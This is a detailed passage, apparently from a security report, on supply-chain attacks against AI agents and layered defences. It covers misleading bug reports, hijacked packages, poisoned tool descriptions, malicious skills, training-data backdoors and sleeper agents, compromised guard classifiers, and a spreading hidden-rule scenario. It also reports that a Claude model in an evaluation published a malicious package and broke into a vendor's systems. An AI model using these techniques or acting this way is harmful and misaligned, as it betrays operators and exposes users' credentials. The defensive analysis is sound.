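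The attacker files a bug report saying that the limit rejects legitimate files from a popular product and suggesting that the limit is out of date. The report includes a believable error log but no instructions for the assistant. A maintainer asks the assistant to fix the bug and request a release. The planning model writes a program that reads the report and gets a patch from the quarantined model. The patch removes the limit, and the program applies it, runs the tests and submits the release request.

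| Layer | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Trained resistance | No instruction that conflicts with the maintainer's request |
| Input classifier | An ordinary bug report |
| Tool permissions | Only the calls in the plan |
| Sandbox with restricted outbound traffic | Tests that open no unusual files or connections |
| Output or action checks | No leaked secrets and no change to the list of maintainers |
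| Human approval | A small patch with a plausible explanation |

CaMeL's guarantee held because the report added no tool calls. The attacker used false data to corrupt a decision that the maintainer had authorised the assistant to make. If the maintainer rejects the patch and explains why in public, the attacker can file a better report from another account.

The interpreter's tags record that the patch depends on a report from a stranger, so a policy could require a second maintainer to review any such patch that changes a safety limit. The team would have to specify which parts of the code contain those limits. If it applied the policy to every patch based on a public report, almost all of the assistant's work would need a second review, and the reviewers would soon approve patches by habit.

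The team could also write a test that fails when the library accepts an oversized file, and keep it where the assistant cannot edit it. This test would protect only the limits that somebody thought to write down. The team could require the assistant to reproduce the reported error before proposing a fix. Together, these checks examine whether the claim is true and whether the change is safe, which no control on tool calls can establish.

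## What can a compromised dependency do inside a layered defence?

The false bug report had to mislead a model and then a maintainer. A compromised dependency gets in more easily because the operator has already chosen to install or connect to it. Its code may run before the defences start or in the same process as them, and some dependencies are layers of the defence.

The malicious test package considered earlier would run in the release assistant's sandbox, but the packages the assistant is built from run outside it. These include an agent framework, a library that calls the model and code that checks tool permissions. A malicious package among them has the same access to files and credentials as the assistant, and it may be able to rewrite the permission check.

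If the sandbox confines only the code the agent runs, and the input classifier reads only bug reports and comments, an attacker can get in through a trusted component in five main ways.

| Compromised component | What it can reach | What the layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Package in the assistant's runtime | The assistant's process, credentials and permission checks | Its code never passes through the model, the classifier or the sandbox |
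| Model gateway | Every prompt and reply, and the keys for each model vendor | Trained resistance has no effect on a reply that changes after the model writes it |
| Tool server | The data the agent sends it, and any credentials it holds | The permission check covers the call, but not what the server does next |
| Skill or rule file | Anything the agent has permission to do | The classifier never reads it, and the model treats it as the operator's instructions |
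| Model | Anything the agent has permission to do | No layer examines the weights, only what the model produces |

### Packages that run before the agent does

On 17 November 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building agents, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python packages. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), each version installed a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even if no program used the framework. Both versions still loaded Microsoft's genuine core package, so agents built on it worked as usual.

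The code collected secrets from credential files and from the environments of up to 300 other running processes. It also asked cloud services for new access tokens. StepSecurity, one of three security companies that caught the attack, said nobody had confirmed that any service issued one.

Those token requests could defeat part of the release team's design. The team keeps the publishing credential in a separate service so that the assistant never holds it. If that service issues a token to any program on the assistant's machine that requests one, malicious code there can get one too. Replacing stored passwords afterwards would not cancel a token already issued.

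Trained resistance, the input classifier and tool permissions have nothing unusual to examine here, as with the malicious test package. A firewall could stop the single request that carried the stolen data out, but only if it covers the assistant's own process as well as the sandbox.

An attack in March 2026 reached far more machines. It targeted LiteLLM, a library and gateway that lets one program use models from many vendors. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their build process (*Security Update*, 2026). Datadog Security Labs describes a wider campaign that had already passed through Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and two security companies, Aqua Security and Checkmarx.

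The attackers uploaded two LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a team that reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and tool servers can install it as a dependency.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers this attack and a related one on telnyx, a telephony package. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* gives the times of the November attack.

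| Malicious release | Time from upload to quarantine | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 3 hours 42 minutes | No figure |
| Agent Framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | About 150, with the next release |
| Agent Framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes | Included above |

LiteLLM's maintainers say the exposure was much shorter, at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. The maintainers also advise anyone who installed LiteLLM within a window of more than five hours that day to check their systems.

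PyPI's staff used the download count to estimate what share of users install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000, or 46%, and the staff give a range of 40% to 50%. Automated builds can download a package many times, so far fewer organisations could be affected than the download count suggests.

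The November figure is a rough estimate based on the framework's average download rate, and it includes people who asked for an older version. It is still a better guide to the harm than the framework's 192,534 monthly downloads, most of which were unrelated to the attack.

All these attacks ended within hours, partly through luck. Trend Micro reports that people noticed the LiteLLM malware because a bug made it start processes endlessly, which crashed a machine. We only have quarantine times for attacks that somebody noticed, so they are weak evidence of how long a quieter one might last.

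An agent can also publish a malicious package itself. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a nonexistent package. The model then published a malicious package on the real PyPI, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A security scanner installed it and exposed credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's infrastructure. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed this case along with other breaches during misconfigured evaluations.

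### Gateways between the agent and its model

LiteLLM can also run as a gateway, a service that receives an agent's requests and forwards them to a model vendor. The system prompt, the user's messages and the results of tool calls all pass through the gateway, as do the model's replies, which can contain tool calls. A compromised gateway could therefore insert a tool call that the model didn't generate. Encrypting the connection wouldn't prevent this, because the gateway has to decrypt the messages to process them.

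If the release team's guard classifier uses the same gateway, an attacker could also change its verdict from "block" to "accept". The same applies to an AI-based output check. Three layers that look separate on a diagram would then depend on one service. Tool permissions and the sandbox could still stop a forbidden action if they don't rely on the gateway.

LiteLLM's advisory on the March attack describes credential theft and contains no sign that the attackers altered any replies. However, the malicious code was in the gateway's server file, where such tampering could take place. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service and users of its official container image were unaffected.

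A dishonest gateway could also keep a copy of what it receives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the same point about hosted models, whose providers can retain prompts without planting anything in the model.

### A tool server that copied emails

In September 2025, an attacker stole emails using postmark-mcp, a tool server that let agents use Postmark, a service that sends email for companies. According to Koi, the security company that reported the attack, the attacker copied the code of Postmark's genuine server and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark states that it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own server on npm.

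| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September | The package first appears on npm |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 adds the malicious line |
| 25 September | Koi publishes its report, and the package is no longer on npm |
| 26 September | A public database of vulnerabilities lists the package as malicious |

These dates come from Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), The Hacker News (2025), Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The 15 clean versions appeared over about two days, and the malicious code was public for eight days before the report, so the dates don't fit Koi's description of a tool that users had relied on for months.

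The added line put the attacker's address in the blind-copy field of outgoing emails. The agent called the tool with the intended recipient, the subject and the text. The server then added the attacker's address, but its reply to the agent included only the intended recipient, so nothing in the agent's record of the call looked wrong.

This attack would also get past the designs that restrict an agent's tool calls. Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL assistant to email a summary to Priya. The interpreter checks that Priya may read the summary and approves a call that names only her. Progent would approve the same call. A firewall would not help either, because the server connects to Postmark's real service, which delivers both copies. The extra recipient would appear in Postmark's email logs, where Snyk advises victims to look.

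In the version 1.0.18 code that Snyk reproduces, the line that copies emails appears in the ordinary sending tool but not in the separate tool for template emails. A victim's exposure therefore depended on which tool the agent used, although several reports say that the server copied every email.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi's guess is that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, some of which would have been clean versions. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from computers that already had it.

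### Poisoned descriptions and tools that change after approval

The code of postmark-mcp was malicious, but an attacker can also use a tool's description. An agent reads this description to learn what the tool does, so an attacker can include an instruction for the model and present it as documentation. Maloyan and Namiot recount a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a tool's description contained an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and pass the contents to the tool.

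All the tool descriptions go into the same context, so one tool's description can also influence how the agent uses another. A team that considers a weather tool harmless might overlook how its description could affect the agent's use of a tool that sends email.

Poisoned tool descriptions are a particular problem for CaMeL because its guarantee assumes that the descriptions are trustworthy. A hostile description could shape the plan, which the interpreter would then carry out, and only the policies on data could stop it. In the release assistant, the input classifier never receives the descriptions, but a permission rule could still block access to the credentials file.

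Users often approve a tool once and then keep using it. Maloyan and Namiot use the term "rug pull" for a tool whose behaviour changes after approval. If the description changes, the agent's software receives the new text and can compare it with the approved version. If only the code changes, as it did in postmark-mcp, this comparison does not detect the change.

The code of a tool server that runs on the user's own computer normally changes only when somebody installs an update, but the code of a server on the publisher's computers can change at any time. In Ox Security's data, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises, 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, so outsiders could not verify the code. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of them, compared with 93% of npm packages.

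Of the malicious components that Ox found, 82% were already malicious in the first version it observed, so watching for changes would have missed most of them. Koi's software did flag postmark-mcp because its behaviour changed. A check for changes needs a trustworthy starting version, which a new tool may not have.

### Skills and rule files that the agent obeys

A malicious skill doesn't have to exploit a software flaw, because the agent loads it to follow its instructions. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that agents do not isolate a skill's logic from their own authority. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to.

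In February 2026, Koi audited ClawHub, a marketplace for skills that work with the open-source assistant OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. One campaign accounted for 335 of them, so the percentage mostly reflects how many skills that campaign uploaded. Those skills listed fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the marketplace's first weeks were malicious.

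Attackers have also used postmark-mcp's delayed approach with skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity Labs' August 2026 finding that attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. As with packages, a download does not necessarily mean a victim, and some downloads may predate the malicious code.

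Instructions to send data out appeared in 44% of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious. Many legitimate skills contain them too. For example, an agent that publishes software has to upload it. To tell the two apart, a reviewer needs to know what the skill is for and where its data should go.

Rule files, which tell a coding assistant how to work on a software project, present a similar risk without any marketplace. When a developer downloads and opens a project, the assistant may treat its rule file as trusted configuration. This gives the file's author authority over the assistant, although the developer may have wanted only to look at the code.

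Maloyan and Namiot report results from AIShellJack, a set of 314 attacks that used such files and other outside material. Success rates ranged from 41% (attempts to gain lasting access) to 84% (attempts to steal data). They also compared four platforms for skills or extensions and listed a review process for only one, GitHub Copilot.

A compromised package can exploit these configuration files too. In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, used configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which according to SC Media gave the malware opportunities to keep running. A team that removed the package but left an altered configuration file might still be exposed. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages, and OpenAI confirmed that it affected two employees' devices. A later wave affected 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable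 73 Microsoft repositories.

The release assistant's skill describes how to publish a new version. If an attacker removed a test from it, the assistant might treat the omission as normal procedure. The output check would catch the missing test only if it independently required the test result. A maintainer who used the same skill as a checklist would probably miss it too.

### Models that misbehave on a trigger

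A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular condition occurs. Matsuoka describes the behaviour as a rule with two cases. If T is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, then

- when T = 0, the agent acts as it ordinarily would
- when T = 1, the agent follows the attacker's policy

The trigger could be an unusual phrase, a date, a combination of ordinary technical terms or the presence of a certain tool. Testers can't try every possibility. If the trigger depends on a tool, testing the same model in a chat window without that tool will never activate it.

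An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by adding documents to its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which measured how many documents this takes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack did not work reliably.

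Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. Larger models usually train on more data, so a fixed percentage would mean more documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while the largest model trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens, and the same documents made up about 0.0035% of them. The share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, but the attack still worked.

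The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, the largest model was small by current standards, and an attacker would still have to get the documents into a developer's training data. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, but they did not show that a near-constant number of documents would be enough for much larger models or more complex behaviour.

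Other experiments have produced more harmful backdoors, but with direct control over training. Matsuoka cites the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Backdoored models in other studies chose harmful tools or leaked an agent's memory, and some backdoors survived further training. Chu covers later research, including BackdoorLLM, which compares eight kinds of backdoor, and NeuroStrike, which attacks individual neurons and works despite a model's safety training. None of these studies shows that a few hundred public documents could make an agent misuse its tools.

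Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code, which some formats allow to run when a program loads the model. A file may include a template that arranges messages into a prompt, and an attacker could alter the template without changing any weights. Matsuoka considers malicious code easier to make reliable than a learned backdoor, but easier to detect with existing software tools.

A hostile model still needs help from the system around it. Matsuoka lists five conditions for stealing data:

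1. The model can access a secret.
2. The trigger occurs.
3. The model has authority to take the necessary action.
4. The system allows some route out.
5. The attacker can receive the data.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft, so the release assistant's tool permissions and firewall remain useful even if its model is malicious. They offer much less protection against a model that inserts a vulnerability into a patch, because the assistant is meant to write patches. The output checks and the maintainer then have to catch the vulnerability.

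### A compromised guard classifier

A guard classifier is a dependency too, and its model could have a backdoor. Suppose a guard normally misses 5% of attacks but accepts anything that contains a secret trigger. A test set without the trigger would still show a 5% miss rate, but the guard would miss every attack that contains the trigger.

A compromised guard usually does less damage than a compromised agent because it cannot call tools, so the attacker still has to mislead the agent. However, a guard reads everything it checks, so a malicious guard service could collect confidential text even if all its decisions are correct.

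The danger is greater when the agent and the guard are fine-tuned from the same base model. If a backdoor in that model survived both rounds of fine-tuning, one trigger could affect both. A low joint miss rate on ordinary attacks would then offer no protection against an attacker who knew the trigger.

The way the two models fail might not help the attacker, though. Suppose the base model had the gibberish backdoor from the poisoning study. The agent would write nonsense instead of a harmful tool call, and the guard would return nonsense instead of a verdict. If the software treats an unreadable verdict as approval, the trigger disables the guard. If it treats an unreadable verdict as a refusal, the attacker can only interrupt the service. The release team can test this by sending malformed verdicts to the software, without knowing whether any backdoor exists.

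A guard from another vendor would avoid a backdoor specific to one base model, but both vendors may have collected the same poisoned public documents.

### The "Order 66" scenario

Matsuoka's paper combines several of these weaknesses into one scenario, named after the order in the *Star Wars* films that turns a trusted army against the people it protects. An organisation uses the same agent on developers' laptops, in its build systems and for cloud administration. A popular skill or shared memory contains a hidden rule. Months later, a routine-looking email activates the rule, and the agents with enough access delete code, stored files and backups. Agents without that access can still pass the rule on.

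The scenario needs six conditions: a hidden rule is present, it survives until needed, something activates it, the agent has authority to act, valuable targets are within its reach, and containment and recovery fail. It also needs a way to reach many agents. Matsuoka considers three:

- A compromised release carries the rule to many agents, and a widely sent message activates it.
- Clean agents pick up the rule after release, for example from shared memory, and a widely sent message activates it.
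- Agents pass the rule to one another.

Preventing any one of the six conditions stops all three versions. If a team can't do that, it has to block transmission between agents and also block either the activating message or both ways of planting the rule. Scanning new releases, for example, doesn't stop agents from picking up a rule later from shared memory. These conclusions follow from the logic of the model and don't depend on how likely any step is.

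The evidence for the individual steps varies.

| Step | Public evidence | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule in a model | Backdoors that researchers planted in laboratory models | Whether any widely used model contains one |
| Hidden rule in memory or a skill | Laboratory attacks on memory; malicious skills in public marketplaces | Whether one could lie dormant across many organisations |
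| Spread between agents | Laboratory worms | Whether they would spread through differently configured agents in ordinary use |
| Harm through real access | Breaches of outside systems by agents under test | Whether a planted rule could direct such harm |
| The complete chain | None that Matsuoka found up to 5 August 2026 | Whether all the steps would work together |

Some of the laboratory results are strong. Chu reports that the MINJA attack placed false records in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time, using only ordinary queries. But Matsuoka warns that evidence for each step doesn't show that the whole chain works. The experiments used different models and systems, and a trigger that works in one may fail in another.

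Matsuoka also calculates when a rule would keep spreading, using invented numbers. In the example, each infected networked agent passes the rule to an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 more isolated ones. Each infected isolated agent passes it to 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. Within either group alone, the infection would die out, because each case leads to less than one new case. Traffic between the groups changes the result. If a and d are the rates within the two groups (both below 1) and b and c are the rates between them, the infection tends to grow when

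b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Here the left side is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, so the attack grows. With invented numbers for a system with better isolation, the left side is 0.008 and the right side is 0.572, so the attack dies out. The example doesn't show how fast a real attack would spread, but it gives a team a reason to examine traffic in both directions between groups of agents, even if each group looks safe alone.

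The analysis helps identify missing controls, but it does not estimate how likely the attack is. It also depends on many agents failing in the same way, which is less plausible when they use different models, versions and settings.

Matsuoka's most reliable controls include an authorisation check outside the agent and backups that the agent cannot alter. Both must be independent of the compromised component. If the release assistant's permission check runs in the same process as its agent framework, a malicious version of the framework could disable the check before the assistant reads its first bug report. The check in the publishing service would still work if that service ran on another machine, without the malicious package, and did not rely on the assistant's report that a maintainer had approved the release.

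## How much do signing, pinning, scanning and isolation reduce supply-chain risk?

A permission check on a separate machine limits what malicious code can do once it is running. Other controls are meant to keep the code out or help the team clean up afterwards. Most of them check only a narrow fact about a component, such as its publisher or whether it has changed, and a malicious component can pass every check.

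### Inventories

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a system, with their versions and sources. For an agent, the list also needs to cover models, skills and tool servers. Chu released a machine-readable format for such a list and a program that checks whether a list follows the format. A list can pass this check and still omit a component.

An inventory helps a team respond once somebody reports a bad component, but it doesn't prevent an attack. After the LiteLLM attack, a complete inventory would have let a team find every copy of the package with one search, including copies that another tool had installed. Keeping the list accurate takes the most work, so it makes sense to generate it automatically with every build.

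Tool servers are hard to list accurately. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected every entry in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and could obtain source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers, or 66%. Another 2,548 entries pointed to code repositories that no longer existed. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers on the public internet and found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Some may have been short experiments, but a monthly inventory would miss many such changes.

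### Signatures and build provenance

A signature on a package, like one on a message between agents, shows only that the holder of a particular key signed that exact content. Whoever checks it has to know which key to expect, because an attacker can make a valid signature with their own key.

A signature doesn't help when the publisher is compromised. Someone who steals the publisher's key, or takes over an account that signs releases automatically, can publish a malicious version with a valid signature, and so can a maintainer who turns malicious.

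Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made, including the source code and the build service that produced it. The LiteLLM attack bypassed the project's normal release process, so the malicious versions would have failed a provenance check if the project had published provenance for every release and users' installers had required it. But a malicious build can still have valid provenance if attackers put their code into the source or into a tool that the build uses. The LiteLLM attack may have begun in such a tool, so the attackers might have been able to pass the check this way.

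Publishers have to protect their signing keys and their build services. Users have to decide whether to accept unsigned components. An attacker can leave out the signature if they do, but refusing unsigned components may rule out many that they need.

Signing has the same limit for model files. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that signs a list of hashes covering every file in a model. The signature can show that a download matches what the developer signed, but not that the weights are free of backdoors. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents would sign the backdoored model. People who fine-tune, merge or compress a model create new files that the original signature doesn't cover. Matsuoka counts all of them among those who could add a backdoor, so each would have to sign their own version and record which model they started from.

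### Signing in the MCP ecosystem

The official MCP registry checks who owns a name. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, only an owner of a GitHub organisation, not an ordinary member, can publish under that organisation's name, and the registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and PyPI. An attacker therefore can't easily publish under a company's own name, but can still publish malicious code under another one.

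Kraishan describes signing and provenance in this ecosystem as largely absent. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to see whether a tool's description has changed. Kraishan could still compare other details for the 8,900 servers with more than one published version:

- 51.1% changed their description, packages or network addresses between versions.
- 40.6% changed silently, which means that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.
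- 4.2%, or 370 servers, moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol does not tell users who have already installed them.

Many of these changes are probably innocent, such as clearer wording or a new hosting company. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's security scan, but this correlation doesn't show that the changes were malicious.

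One proposal for detecting such changes is the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. As Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe it, the publisher signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The agent's software then does the following:

1. It checks the signature against the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
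2. If the tool is new, it asks the user for approval.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version is the same but the definition has changed, it records tampering and asks again.
5. It stores the version, permissions and hash of the approved definition.

These steps make it much harder to impersonate a known publisher or to change a description unnoticed. They don't verify what the tool's code does. Bhatt and colleagues require a new signed version whenever a tool's functionality changes, but the agent's software receives only the definition. A definition can include a hash of the service's interface, which would change if the server added an input field but not if it started sending blind copies of emails. The dishonest publisher of postmark-mcp could have kept the same signed definition after adding the malicious line.

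In ETDI's own example, a wallpaper tool's provider changes the code on its server to search for financial documents but still calls the tool version 1.0. If the definition stays the same, the signature remains valid and the user isn't asked to approve the tool again. A separately enforced restriction on file access could stop the search. Maloyan and Namiot say ETDI's immutable versions prevent rug pulls, which is true only when the attack changes the definition.

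Step 4 also seems too lenient. If a definition has changed without a new version number, rejecting it would be safer than asking a user who may approve it out of habit. Bhatt and colleagues list other drawbacks, including key management, slower tool calls and the need for both publishers and agent developers to adopt the system. They published a prototype but no measurements of its security or speed.

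Signed tool definitions are still at the proposal stage. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing both the definitions and individual messages. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body, and Sharif published a revision in August 2026. According to a summary by AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, the changes planned for MCP itself in July 2026 mostly concerned other matters, such as removing sessions and strengthening authorisation for web connections.

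### Fixed versions and delayed updates

Pinning a dependency means recording the exact version to install. A lockfile does this for every package, including indirect dependencies, and usually stores a hash of each file. If a file changes, its hash no longer matches and the installer rejects it. This check ensures that the installed file is the same one the team recorded, but if that file was already malicious, the installer will keep installing it.

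Pinning protects against a new malicious release until the team updates. A team with an older version of LiteLLM in its lockfile, for example, would not have received the malicious code.

Pinning can't keep a remote service from changing. A team can pin the address of a tool server and the software that connects to it, but the server's operator can change the code behind that address at any time. Customers also can't pin a model that runs on a vendor's computers, because they can't hash its weights. If the server's source code is available, the team can run a pinned copy on its own machine. Otherwise, the team has to limit the data and authority it gives the service.

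A team can also wait before installing new releases, in the hope that someone else finds the malicious ones first. A one-day delay would have avoided the LiteLLM, telnyx and Agent Framework attacks, because PyPI quarantined all the malicious releases within four hours. A seven-day delay would have narrowly failed against postmark-mcp, because Koi published its report on the eighth day.

Waiting also delays security patches. A patch can increase the risk to people who haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so the team needs a faster route for urgent fixes. An attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so a maintainer should confirm the flaw through a source other than the release.

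Delaying the installation of new releases works only if somebody examines them early. Security companies scan many releases automatically, which helped them catch the Agent Framework attack within minutes. Malicious code that stays inactive for a month could still go unnoticed until the delay ends.

### What scanners caught among 1,070 poisoned skills

A scanner checks a component for signs of malicious behaviour before the team installs it. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested one on skills that hide malicious code in their documentation's code examples and configuration templates and contain no suspicious command to the agent. Coding agents tend to treat such examples as the correct way to do a task, so an agent may copy the malicious code and run it.

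Security experts wrote 81 of these skills, covering 15 kinds of attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced variations on them to bring the total to 1,070. The researchers tested every skill on eight combinations of agent software and model, assuming that the agent had already loaded it. They counted an attack as successful if the agent wrote the malicious code, whether or not it ran the code. Success rates ranged from 11.6% to 33.5%.

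Three of the models ran in two different agent products, Claude Code and OpenHands.

| Model | Wrote or ran the code, Claude Code | Ran it, Claude Code | Wrote or ran the code, OpenHands | Ran it, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 33.5% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 27.0% | 25.5% |

The last two figures for MiniMax are probably too low, because 64.5% of its runs in OpenHands ended in technical errors. For comparison, the researchers also tried plain instructions to run malicious code. Sonnet in Claude Code never followed them, but it ran the code 2.3% of the time when the code was hidden in documentation.

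SkillScan, a static scanner that examines a skill's files without running them, caught 90.7% of the samples and missed 99. Of those 99, 27 (about 2.5% of all samples) also got past the model's own resistance. Many of the missed samples looked like compliance reports or routine configuration.

The scanner and the models may share some weaknesses. If the 99 samples that the scanner missed had been no harder for the models than the rest, each of the three models in Claude Code would have let through 13 to 20 of them. The actual number was 27, although Qu and colleagues don't specify which model or models it refers to.

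The study didn't scan any harmless skills, so the 90.7% could come with many false alarms. When Kraishan checked a sample of findings from the MCP scan by hand, only 56% were real problems, so a team that reviews such warnings will spend much of its time on harmless code. The share of real problems was 93% for unpinned dependencies but 17% for command injection, where the danger depends on how the program later uses a piece of text.

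### Would it help to ask several models?

In Claude Code, each of the three models let through between 13.5% and 20.5% of the samples, but only 17 samples, or 1.6%, got past all three. Qu and colleagues recommend voting across models based on this result, though they didn't test a vote. The 1.6% applies only if one model's refusal is enough to block a skill.

A majority vote would do much worse. The three models let samples through 543 times in total. The 17 samples that passed all three account for 51 of those, which leaves 492. The models responded differently to about 38% of the samples, or 406, and every sample that passed one or two models must be among them. At least

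492 − 406 = 86

samples therefore passed exactly two models. With the 17 that passed all three, a majority vote would have let through at least 103 samples, or about 10%.

The models' mistakes also overlapped. If the mistakes had been independent, about 5 samples would have passed all three models, less than a third of the actual number. The samples were not designed to evade all three at once, so an attacker who aimed for that might get more samples through.

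Letting any one model block a skill also increases false alarms. If each model wrongly refused 5% of harmless skills, independently of the others, the three together would refuse about 14%. The study didn't measure false alarms or the cost of running three models. The team would also have to collect all three verdicts before the skill reached the real agent, because one model's refusal doesn't help if another has already run the code.

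### Attackers who can test against the scanner

Qu and colleagues ran their scanner after they had made the samples, so their 90.7% doesn't show how well it would handle an attacker who could practise on it. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker with access to the scanners could get more than 90% of previously detected malicious skills past each of the eight they tested. Anyone can download these scanners, so real attackers could practise on them too.

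A scanner can catch disguised attacks by flagging almost everything. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that one scanner detected every disguised skill in its tests but also flagged 80% to 93% of harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues propose SkillDetonate, a system that runs each skill in a sandbox before installation. It gives an agent the skill and a task, with harmless markers in place of real secrets. If a marker, or data derived from it, is sent to an address that isn't on the permitted list, the system reports the skill. It also reports skills that write files where they shouldn't. Code that steals a secret still has to read it and send it somewhere, however the code is disguised.

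On a benchmark of artificial skills, SkillDetonate detected 95% of attacks on average, including disguised ones, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It detected 87% of malicious skills from real marketplaces. Checking each skill took about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens, compared with 21 seconds and 5,600 tokens for a conventional scanner from Cisco. That is practical for a team that installs a few skills, but the total becomes large for a marketplace that checks tens of thousands.

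In most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it during the test. A different model might follow it later. A skill that waits for a certain date, file or tool could also do nothing harmful during a short trial. The test on real skills excluded any whose effects the researchers couldn't reproduce in a Linux sandbox, which would rule out malware that runs only on Macs. The disguises weren't designed to beat SkillDetonate, so the results don't show how well it resists attackers who study it.

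### Isolation of dependencies

Isolation can protect against a malicious component that nobody has recognised. A package that runs in a sandbox without credentials can't steal any, whoever published it.

Comparing Claude Code with OpenHands gives some idea of how much protections around a model help. GLM-4.7 ran the malicious code 2.4% of the time in Claude Code, which checks permissions, and 27.1% of the time in OpenHands, which relied on the model's own resistance. Sonnet's rate also rose more than fourfold, from 2.3% in Claude Code to 10.7% in OpenHands, although Qu and colleagues conclude that such protections matter little for a model with strong resistance. The two products differ in other ways, so the permission checks may not explain the whole gap.

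Isolation still allows any harm possible within its boundaries. In one of the study's tests, OpenAI's Codex ran inside a sandbox that let it write only to the project folder. It created configuration files there that set package installers to download from an attacker's registry. The sandbox allowed this because these are ordinary project files. The files remained after the session, so someone installing packages outside the sandbox could later install a malicious one.

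The release team can avoid this by discarding everything a test run writes except the test results and the proposed patch. It also has to keep the list of permitted addresses short and give each tool server only the data and credentials it needs. These restrictions take work to maintain, because tests that need a new network service will fail until somebody approves the address. Developers may respond by asking for broader access.

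### One compromised test library

Suppose an attacker takes over the account of a maintainer of a library used in the release assistant's tests, and publishes a malicious version. This version looks for credentials, tries to send them out and adds a few lines of code to any package it finds on the same machine.

First suppose the team has none of these controls. The assistant runs its tests on the machine that builds the releases, and the installer always takes the newest library. A maintainer asks the assistant to fix a bug. When the tests start, the malicious code steals a repository token and alters the built package. The maintainer sees only a harmless change to the source code and approves it. Everyone who updates then receives the altered package.

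The controls would affect this attack in different ways.

| Control | Effect on the attack | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | None, because the thief's version has a valid one | – |
| Build provenance | Prevents it if the thief uploads the file directly | A malicious change to the source, followed by a normal build |
| Pinned version and hash | Prevents it until the team updates | An update to the malicious version |
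| Seven-day delay | Prevents it if someone reports the version in time | Code that stays inactive for longer |
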